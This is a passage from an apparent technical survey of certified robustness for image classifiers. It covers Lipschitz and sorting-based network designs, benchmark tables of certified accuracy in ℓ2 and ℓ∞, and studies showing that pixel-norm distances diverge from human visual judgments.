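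A depth of d + ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 1 is always enough. This requirement applies to networks that output exactly 0 or 1, which gives them the largest possible margin. A shallower network may still classify every record correctly with a smaller margin. Shannon's result also concerns most Boolean functions, and those that arise in practice may be much simpler.

These lower bounds are consistent with the universality theorem for sorting networks, because that theorem allows any depth. The construction by Tanielian and colleagues uses about 2 log₂ d layers for the maximum of d inputs, which has d linear pieces, and would use about 2d layers for a function with 2^d pieces.

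Sorting more values at once can replace depth. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* proves that three layers are enough for universality in ℓ∞ if each activation sorts its whole layer. To compute the smaller of max(3, 1) and max(2, 5), for example, the network adds 10 to the second pair and sorts all four values to get 1, 3, 12, 15. The larger value from each pair is now in second or fourth place. Subtracting 10 from the fourth value leaves 3 and 5, and another sort finds the smaller, 3.

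The theorem does not limit width, and such networks proved hard to train. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, the best ℓ∞ results came from two-layer networks that sorted groups of ten values, although three-layer networks can represent more functions. The networks showed no sign of overfitting, so the paper concludes that optimization is the main difficulty.

### The ℓ∞-distance neuron

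Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, had already designed a network that avoids weighted sums altogether. Each neuron computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest absolute difference between its input and a stored vector w, plus a bias. By the triangle inequality, moving x by some ℓ∞ distance changes u by at most that distance. Each layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ without any limit on w, and so is the whole network. The class scores are the negatives of the last layer's outputs.

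The design does not carry over to ℓ2, because a layer of k identical ℓ2-distance neurons can multiply the ℓ2 norm of an input change by √k, even though each neuron is 1-Lipschitz.

To compute a maximum, set every entry of w to −c and set b to −c, where c is large enough that no xi + c is negative. Then

‖x − w‖∞ + b = max |xi + c| − c = max xi.

For x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), c = 1 and every entry of w set to −1, the absolute differences between x and w are 1.2, 1.9 and 1.4. The neuron subtracts 1 from the largest difference and returns 0.9, which is the largest input. If we set every entry of w to +1 instead, the differences are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, and the neuron returns 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is minus the smallest input.

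When the inputs are 0 or 1 and b = −1, each neuron can act as an OR gate. An entry of −1 in w includes the corresponding feature, 2 includes its negation, and 1/2 leaves it out. For example, w = (−1, 1/2, 2) computes "x1 or not x3". Every Boolean function is an OR of ANDs, and an AND is the negation of an OR of negated features, so two layers can represent any Boolean function exactly.

Two layers are also enough to compute order statistics. The k-th largest value is the maximum, over all groups of k coordinates, of the smallest value in each group. For example, the median of a, b and c is max(min(a, b), min(a, c), min(b, c)). But the number of groups grows quickly, from 252 for the fifth largest of ten values to about 10^234 for the middle of 784 values. A network with more layers can instead sort the values in steps, so its size grows only polynomially with d.

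Zhang, Cai and colleagues also prove that networks of width d + 2 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function in ℓ∞ on a bounded domain. For a target function g, they place a pyramid at each point z of a fine grid, with height g(z) − ‖x − z‖∞ at x. Because g is 1-Lipschitz, no pyramid rises above g, and each touches g at its own grid point. The maximum of the pyramids is therefore close to g everywhere, and the network computes this maximum one step at a time. The number of grid points, and therefore the size of the network, grows exponentially with d.

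The main difficulty in training is that the largest difference usually comes from a single coordinate, so the gradient has only one non-zero entry. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found that when they trained directly from a random start, fewer than 1% of the parameters were updated in a pass through the data. They therefore start with an ℓ8 distance, whose gradient involves every coordinate, gradually raise the exponent to 1,000, and finish with the true ℓ∞ distance. The guarantee applies only after this last step. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) improves the training further with the same neurons, although Zhang and colleagues could not make its method work well on a dataset with 200 classes.

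### SortNet

An ℓ∞-distance neuron uses only the largest difference. Zhang and colleagues generalize it in SortNet, whose neurons compute

w · sort(σ(x + b)), with |w1| + … + |wd| ≤ 1.

Each neuron has its own bias vector b, σ is a 1-Lipschitz activation, and sort arranges the values from largest to smallest. Setting σ(t) = |t| and w = (1, 0, …, 0) gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron. SortNet reproduces any GroupSort network on a bounded domain when σ(t) = t and the biases keep groups of values apart, as in the example with 10.

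Sorting separately for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so the practical version fixes the weights at wk = (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1. In training, the program drops each value with probability ρ and takes the largest of those that remain. The result is the k-th largest value when that value is kept and the k − 1 larger ones are dropped. This happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), which is wk, so the average result is exactly the weighted sum.

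For the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, the weights are 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063, and both methods give about 0.748. This equality holds for a single neuron with fixed inputs. In a network with several layers, the average output under random masking can differ from the output without it.

Masking resembles dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units to reduce overfitting. It also saves computation because the program can skip the dropped units. The maximum still has a sparse gradient, so Zhang and colleagues also raise an exponent gradually during training, as in the earlier networks.

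For predictions, the program uses no random masks and keeps only the ten largest values. With ρ = 0.3, the omitted terms add up to at most about six millionths of the largest value. Omitting them cannot raise the sum of the weights above 1, so the certificate remains valid for the shortened calculation. Setting ρ to zero gives the ℓ∞-distance network again. In tests on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was often more than five percentage points higher with ρ near 0.3 than with ρ = 0.

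### Images and tables with few columns

For images, these results favour order statistics over elementwise activations when the guarantee is in ℓ∞. Detecting a feature that can appear anywhere in an image means computing an OR over many positions, which raises a similar problem even though a single pixel rarely decides what a photograph shows. The theorem does not cover max pooling, a common layer that keeps the largest value in each region, because the maximum is an order statistic.

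With elementwise activations, ℓ2 layer limits can give a better ℓ∞ certificate than ℓ∞ layer limits. The maximum is also 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, and networks with absolute-value activations can compute it exactly under ℓ2 limits. On the OR dataset, such a network can certify an ℓ2 radius of 1/2, which implies an ℓ∞ radius of 1/(2√d). For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 2.3 grey levels, compared with 0.04 under ℓ∞ layer limits.

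Zhang and colleagues tested only images, but their bounds depend only on the number of inputs, so we can infer what they imply for tables. Elementwise activations remain limited even when a table has few columns. Suppose a rule flags a patient if any of ten measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1, is high. On the corresponding OR dataset, the certified radius is at most 0.05 under ℓ∞ layer limits, while converting from ℓ2 gives almost 0.16 and a sorting network can reach 0.5. Such rules are probably more common in tables than in photographs, because a single column can decide the outcome.

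The depth requirements are easy to meet for small tables. With ten columns, a MaxMin network needs five layers to compute the maximum and at most 15 to compute any Boolean function. A two-layer ℓ∞-distance network can also compute any Boolean function of ten inputs with at most 1,024 hidden units. For 784 pixels, the same general constructions use 795 layers in the MaxMin network or up to 2^784 hidden units in the ℓ∞-distance network.

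The larger radii are useful only if the columns can take intermediate values. A yes-or-no column coded as 1 and 0 can change only by 1, so even a radius of 1/2 covers no other valid record.

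## What certified image classifiers achieve in ℓ2 and ℓ∞

Most measurements of certified accuracy come from a few image datasets, each with its own standard radii. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but are divided into 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version with 200 classes and 64×64 images. On CIFAR-10, the best networks certify about 82% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 65% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is 41%.

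### The standard radii in grey levels

A colour pixel has three values, each on a scale of 255 grey levels. The table shows how far these values can move within a certificate if only one changes, or if all change equally.

| Certified radius | Image size | One value changes by | Every value changes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 in ℓ2 | 32×32 | 36 levels | 0.65 levels |
| 108/255 in ℓ2 | 32×32 | 108 levels | 1.95 levels |
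| 36/255 in ℓ2 | 224×224 | 36 levels | 0.09 levels |
| 1 in ℓ2 | 224×224 | 255 levels | 0.66 levels |
| 2/255 in ℓ∞ | any | 2 levels | 2 levels |
| 8/255 in ℓ∞ | any | 8 levels | 8 levels |

An ordinary network can fail well inside the smallest of these ℓ2 radii. Brau and colleagues tested a ResNet-56 on a CIFAR-10 image, and its margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average fall of about 146 per unit of distance. Changing one channel value by 18 levels, or every channel value by a third of a level, moves the image the same distance.

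In their 1-Lipschitz network, the margin can fall by at most √2 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so a margin of 0.34 is enough to certify a radius of about 0.24 around the same image. If the network classifies the image correctly, the image counts towards certified accuracy at 36/255 (0.14) but not at 72/255 (0.28).

### Results in ℓ2

The strongest recent ℓ2 results come from two designs, BRONet and LipNeXt. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build the orthogonal matrices of BRONet from reflections:

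W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a tall matrix of freely trainable numbers. The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Subtracting this projection twice reverses that part of the vector and leaves the rest alone, so the length stays the same. If V is the single column (1, 0), for example, W turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4). The formula needs no iterative approximation, and for convolutions the program applies it at each frequency.

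Lai and colleagues also changed the training loss, multiplying the usual penalty by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class after lowering that class's score. Images that already have large margins then have little influence on training. On ImageNet, the new loss raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Changing the pooling layer raised it to 37.1%, and using the reflection layers raised it to 37.6%, so the loss accounts for more than half of the improvement.

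Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel horizontally or vertically and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The shifts are based on a proof by Hu and colleagues that a one-channel convolution that wraps around at the border preserves all ℓ2 distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may reverse its sign.

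LipNeXt's optimizer keeps the network's matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by a matrix exponential at every step. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough, and the program corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet takes 17.8 minutes for a LipNeXt with two billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million. Part of this speed comes from low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

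The table gives clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images classified correctly) and certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii, all in per cent. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
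| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | no | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
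| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt beats a BRONet of nearly equal size by 0.6, 2.0 and 3.4 percentage points in certified accuracy at the three radii. Its advantage on ImageNet is less clear. Hu and colleagues report a 3% improvement at 36/255, but LipNeXt gains only half a point over the BRONet that used generated images, despite having 23 times as many parameters. Its gain in clean accuracy is larger, at 4.7 points.

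The best network also depends on the radius. Among CIFAR-10 networks that used no generated images, a 2022 design called AOL has the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255, at 49.0%. Its clean accuracy is 71.6%, ten points below BRONet's. Training for a larger radius also lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter LipNeXt for a radius of 1, the usual test for randomized smoothing. It certifies 22.4% of images at that radius, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network, but its clean accuracy drops from 57.0% to 41.0%.

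These figures are lower bounds on the true robust accuracy. When Lai and colleagues attacked a smaller BRONet on CIFAR-10, it classified 76.1% of images correctly at 36/255, compared with a certified accuracy of 69.9%. At 108/255, its accuracy was 62.6% under attack and 40.4% certified. For about a fifth of the images at this larger radius, the attack failed but the prediction is not certified, so its robustness is unknown.

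### Results in ℓ∞

In 2022, SortNet, the network of sorting neurons from the previous section, certified 56.94% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255. On ImageNet reduced to 64×64 pixels, it certified 9.54% at 1/255. Ordinary ReLU networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) have since overtaken it at the smaller radii.

IBP replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer. The starting intervals together form exactly the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. IBP certifies the prediction if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score. The intervals can be much too wide because they ignore how units depend on one another. For example, if h lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places h − h between −1 and 1, although it is always zero. Training on the worst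 case within the intervals makes them tighter but restricts the network and lowers its clean accuracy.

Recent methods therefore give the interval loss a small weight and combine it with adversarial training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) present AD-CERT, which first trains a "teacher" network to resist attacks. It then trains a "student" of the same architecture to minimise the interval loss and to reproduce, on attacked images, the class probabilities that the teacher gives to the clean ones. After training, a verifier tries to prove that each prediction is robust, splitting the problem into smaller cases whenever its bounds are too loose.

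| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | SortNet, clean / certified (%) | IBP alone, clean / certified (%) | AD-CERT, clean / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

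The leading family therefore depends on the radius. ReLU networks with interval-based training are well ahead at 1/255 and 2/255, while SortNet still leads by 4.5 points at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits the 8/255 test from its comparison of progress on ReLU networks because Lipschitz methods are so clearly ahead there. SortNet is also still used as a baseline, for example in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*.

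Among the interval-based methods, the ranking depends on how much clean accuracy a user will give up. CC-Dist, which also learns from a teacher, certifies 64.60% at 2/255, slightly less than AD-CERT, but its clean accuracy is 2.3 points higher. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) tuned four older methods over the whole range of trade-offs. Of these, MTL-IBP and SABR gave the best trade-offs at 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

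Certified accuracy depends heavily on whether a network was trained for provability. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 teacher classified 41.99% of images correctly under attack, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten predictions it tried within 1,000 seconds each. The student classified 36.69% correctly under attack, and the verifier proved nearly all of these, 35.84% of the images. The student was about five points less accurate than the teacher under attack and 20 points less accurate on clean images.

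### Why the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ percentages are hard to compare

LipNeXt certifies 81.7% at 36/255 in ℓ2, and AD-CERT certifies 65.08% at 2/255 in ℓ∞. These guarantees cover different sets of changes, and neither implies the other. The LipNeXt figure also benefits from generated images, which AD-CERT did not use.

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 implies an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95 grey levels, which allows a closer comparison. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at this ℓ2 radius. This is about the same as SortNet and plain IBP achieve at an ℓ∞ radius of two grey levels, and nine points less than AD-CERT, although LipNeXt has much higher clean accuracy. The conversion doesn't help at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which would require an ℓ2 radius about four times as large.

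Lai and colleagues tested BRONet, which they trained only for ℓ2, against ℓ∞ attacks. At 2/255, it classified 68.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about the same as the 68.4% for AD-CERT, which was trained for ℓ∞. For changes this small, AD-CERT's main advantage is that its robustness can be proved. At 8/255, BRONet fell to 21.0%, compared with 36.7% for AD-CERT, so for larger changes the norm used in training affects the robustness itself.

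### More data and larger models

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points to certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. They trained longer on the smaller subsets so that every network received the same computation. Increasing computation without adding data helped much less.

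Generated images extend this trend, but each doubling of the training set adds less. BRONet's four million generated images made its CIFAR-10 training set about 81 times larger, or more than six doublings. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 7.7 points, or about 1.2 per doubling. Prach and Lampert also found that the gains from generated images eventually diminished at a fixed model size, and suggest that the images' lower quality may contribute. Generated images can also bring in outside information. One set was filtered using a model trained on 940 million images.

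Larger models reach higher certified accuracy if there is enough data. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes at an ℓ2 radius of 1. With 32 layers, certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as they increased the width from 1,024 to 4,096, or almost two points for each doubling of the parameters. Adding layers stopped helping at around 64. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling the parameters raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset.

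Prach and Lampert's experiments support this explanation. One of their 1-Lipschitz networks certified almost every training image at a radius of 1 but did much worse on test images, so it had enough capacity to fit the training data robustly. Changing one number in the loss also took a single 1-Lipschitz architecture from 93.2% clean and 0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 to 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy.

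Prach and Lampert prove that a robust classifier can need exponentially more training data than an accurate one. For 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 23 features. The first 22 are each 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of their roughly four million combinations. The last feature is tiny, and its sign always matches the label.

A classifier that reads this sign is always right, but an attacker can erase the sign with a tiny change to that one feature, and a change to a single feature has the same size in every norm. A robust classifier has to learn the rule instead, and 50,000 examples reveal only about 1% of it. On average over all such rules, any learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

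CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on these components alone reached 85% test accuracy, while a 1-Lipschitz network certified just 9% of test images. A 1-Lipschitz network certified 61% with only the first 512 components and 62% with complete images, so the low-variance components add little to certified accuracy.

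Closing the remaining gap may take a very large amount of computation. Brau and colleagues cite work by Bartoldson and colleagues on adversarial training for ℓ∞, which used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured with attacks, not certificates. Extrapolating from their results, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

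## Why pixel distance and visual similarity come apart

A certificate for an image covers every change up to a certain pixel distance, but pixel distance is only a rough guide to whether an image still shows the same thing. A slightly shifted copy of an image can be far from the original in pixel distance, so the certificate may not cover this harmless change. It is more serious when two images that show different things are close together, because a certificate that covers both guarantees that the classifier gives them the same label and therefore mislabels one of them.

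### Three changes to a digit

This example uses three changes to 28×28 images of handwritten digits, with pixel intensities from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first change erases a stroke of ten white pixels, such as the top bar of a 7, which leaves something like a 1. The second brightens every pixel by 0.15, even where this takes the intensity above 1. The third shifts a white vertical bar, two pixels wide and twenty tall, sideways by one pixel. One column of twenty pixels turns black and another turns white, so 40 pixels change by 1.

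| Change | Same digit? | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a ten-pixel stroke | no | 10 | √10 = 3.2 | 1 |
| Brighten every pixel by 0.15 | yes | 118 | 0.15·√784 = 4.2 | 0.15 |
| Shift the bar by one pixel | yes | 40 | √40 = 6.3 | 1 |

Only the erasure alters the digit, so it should be the largest change. Instead, it is the smallest in both ℓ2, where the harmless shift is twice as large, and ℓ1, where the brightening is almost twelve times as large. The order is better in ℓ∞, where the brightening is well below the erasure, but the shift and the erasure are the same size.

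An ℓ2 certificate that covers the brightening therefore also covers the erasure. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 0.15 covers the brightening but not the erasure, as it should. But no useful ℓ∞ certificate covers the shift, because that would require a radius of 1, and a ball that large contains every possible image.

The upper limit on brightness makes little difference to the comparison. White pixels cannot get brighter, but the brightening is still a larger ℓ2 change than the erasure as long as at least 445 of the 784 pixels can brighten by 0.15.

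Real digits follow the same pattern. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out 1s because many of them look like 7s. In ℓ2, the closest pair was a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart, but random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved another 4 by 4.8, and it was still a 4. In ℓ∞, the noise measured 0.3, and the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart. Goodfellow concludes that ℓ∞ is better for digits, because a small ℓ∞ limit stops an attacker from completely erasing or drawing a stroke. The comparison does not include shifts, for which ℓ∞ has no such advantage.

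Slight shifts and rotations of photographs are also large in every norm. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two examples from Engstrom and colleagues, who had shifted and rotated 32×32 photographs of a dog and a horse until a network mistook them for a cat and a truck. The altered photographs still looked like the originals, but they were at least 15.8 away in ℓ2 and 0.87 in ℓ∞, about 112 and 28 times the common test radii of 36/255 and 8/255. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that research on small-norm changes has neglected such cases, and that a classifier should also withstand visible changes that leave the object recognisable.

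### How people judge altered images

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether images that are close in a norm always look alike. In three online studies, they asked 399 people to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw original images, a second saw versions that fool a network but should not fool people, and a third saw versions designed to mislead both. The second and third groups' images were about equally far from the originals. For the digits, distance was the number of changed pixels (ℓ0).

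| Images and size of the change | Correct labels, originals | Versions that fool a network | Versions designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. For the photographs, a program searched for altered versions at the same pixel distance that scored high or low on structural similarity, a standard measure of image quality. At each distance, one version of an image kept its meaning for most people and another often lost it, so we cannot tell from the distance alone whether an altered image keeps its label.

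The digits and the photographs seem to have failed differently. People rated their confidence in the misleading digits at 4.2 out of 5, almost as high as for the originals, so they were reading a different digit. For the misleading photographs, confidence fell from above 4 to about 3, which suggests that many had become unclear without turning into another object.

The changes to the photographs were also much larger than most certificates cover. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is about 42 times as large as a certified radius of 36/255, and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times as large as a radius of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at smaller distances.

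A stricter test is whether people notice any change at all. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) first surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, measured attacks with pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. Half used them because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

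Sen and colleagues used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299×299 pixels. Participants altered each photograph in ten different ways, pressing a key to strengthen each alteration step by step and stopping when the photograph first looked different. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 passed all four attention checks. If perception followed a norm, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be equally far from the original in that norm.

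None of the three norms consistently matched visual similarity. For the panda, the median ℓ1 distance was about 120 times larger for a standard adversarial attack than for a change to 96 scattered pixels. For the macaw, the median ℓ2 distance was 4.2 times larger for a change to the whole photograph than for another attack. For the cat, measured in ℓ∞, people noticed a change to a 101×101 square at 12 grey levels but noticed a change to an 8×12 rectangle only at 35.

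How easily people notice a change depends on where it is in the image, and no ℓp norm can account for this. If we change 288 colour values by the same amount a, the ℓp distance is a·288^(1/p), whichever values we choose. But when Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, the median a at which people noticed was 62 grey levels for values scattered at random and 37 for values around the eyes.

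In the panda photograph, people noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 grey levels, but a change to the whole photograph only at 9.5. Yet in every ℓp norm, a change to the whole photograph is at least as large as the same change to part of it. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edges of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

Among the measures tested, the ℓ3 norm came closest to people's judgments, ahead of ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and several alternatives to pixel norms, though it still varied considerably. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) found that people's judgments of which altered images were closest to an original were consistent with one another but could differ from an ℓ1 ranking, so disagreement between individuals doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

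These results are mainly evidence against the assumption that small-norm attacks are invisible. For certification, invisibility matters less than whether people would still give the image the same label. At least half of the participants could see the square on the panda at 6 grey levels, within the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but a classifier should still label the image "panda".

### Changes that alter the label inside a certified ball

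An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's prediction while the true label stays the same. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the true label changes but the prediction does not.

A digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 is easy to fool. Most pixels in these images are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding removes most ℓ∞ changes smaller than 0.5, including some that people can plainly see. For example, a stroke drawn at an intensity of 0.49 on a black background disappears. Jacobsen and colleagues show pairs of images that people read as different digits, such as a 1 and a 4, but that become identical after rounding.

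They also developed an automatic attack that uses no information about the classifier:

1. Take a test image and the training images of other digits. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images by amounts that should not change what they show.
2. Choose one of these images that lies close to the test image.
3. Move each pixel of the test image towards the chosen image, by at most the permitted ℓ∞ amount.

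In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tried this attack at ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 and 0.4, and one of them also edited 50 test images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At 0.3, the automatic attack succeeded on 21% of images and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. The 21% may be too high, because Jacobsen and colleagues had counted only 14 clear label changes among 100 images at the same limit.

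The 0.4 examples exposed a problem with a published digit classifier with 87% certified accuracy at that radius. On the 100 automatic examples, the classifier gave the original test label 96% of the time but matched human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it matched human labels 12% of the time. The certificates were mathematically correct, since they guaranteed only that the prediction would not change. The mistake was to assume that every image in the ball had the same true label as the test image at its centre. A Lipschitz network with certificates at that radius would have the same problem.

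Networks built to resist attacks agreed with people less often on these examples than an undefended network did. Among the automatically generated examples at 0.4 that had changed people's labels, the undefended network agreed with people on 51%, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended networks. This comparison uses only a few dozen images, but Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks trained against larger ℓ∞ changes agreed with people less often.

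### When a larger certified radius is a fault

For a given image, let ε* be the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently. If a classifier labels the first image correctly and its certified radius there is larger than ε*, the certificate guarantees that it gives the second image the same label, which is wrong.

In the digit example, erasing the top of the 7 shows that ε* is at most 3.2 in ℓ2. A classifier with a certified ℓ2 radius of 4.3 would be robust to the brightening, but it would also have to classify the 1 left by the erasure as a 7. With a radius of 3, it could classify the 1 correctly, but the guarantee would not cover the brightening. A good classifier can handle both changes, but a single ℓ2 radius cannot express this because the erasure, which should change the label, is smaller in ℓ2 than the brightening, which should not.

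Tramèr and colleagues prove that solving this problem in general is as hard as the original classification task. A solution would be a distance that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. With such a distance, we could classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled example.

Certified accuracy does not reveal the fault, because it uses only the labels of the test images. Above ε*, a higher certified accuracy means the classifier makes more of these errors. The errors can also go unnoticed in training, because the standard handwritten digits are centred, straightened and almost black and white. Even a much larger collection prepared in the same way might contain no images like the altered ones.

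A network can then rely on features that are robust but have little to do with the task. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to predict whether a digit in this dataset is an 8 and remains useful under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large ℓ∞ changes still did worse than an undefended network.

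Photographs of small objects have a similar problem in ℓ2, because replacing the object changes only a small part of the picture. In one ImageNet photograph, Jacobsen and colleagues replaced a tennis ball with a strawberry at an ℓ2 distance of 23.2, while a nearly invisible change to the same photograph measured 24.3. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple at a distance of 19. Both replacements are far outside the ℓ2 radius of 1 often used for ImageNet. The gap between such changes and the usual test radius is narrower in ℓ∞. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a change of 16/255, twice a common test radius, made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

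### Small radii and the separation between classes

The usual reply is that certificates at small radii avoid this fault, because images of different classes are much further apart than the radii in common use. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these distances in the ℓ∞ norm for four datasets (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, 2020). The largest radius at which balls around two images from different classes don't overlap is half the distance between the images.

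| Dataset | Attack radius in common use | Closest training images from different classes | Largest radius that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| ImageNet, selected classes | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last two rows leave out a few images. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 house numbers, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. The ImageNet subset had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. In all four datasets, test images were even further from training images of other classes.

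A classifier based on the nearest labelled point, like the one in the section on approximation, could therefore label all these images correctly and be robust at the usual radii. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle on these datasets. Prach and Lampert make a similar argument from human vision, which is both accurate and unaffected by small changes.

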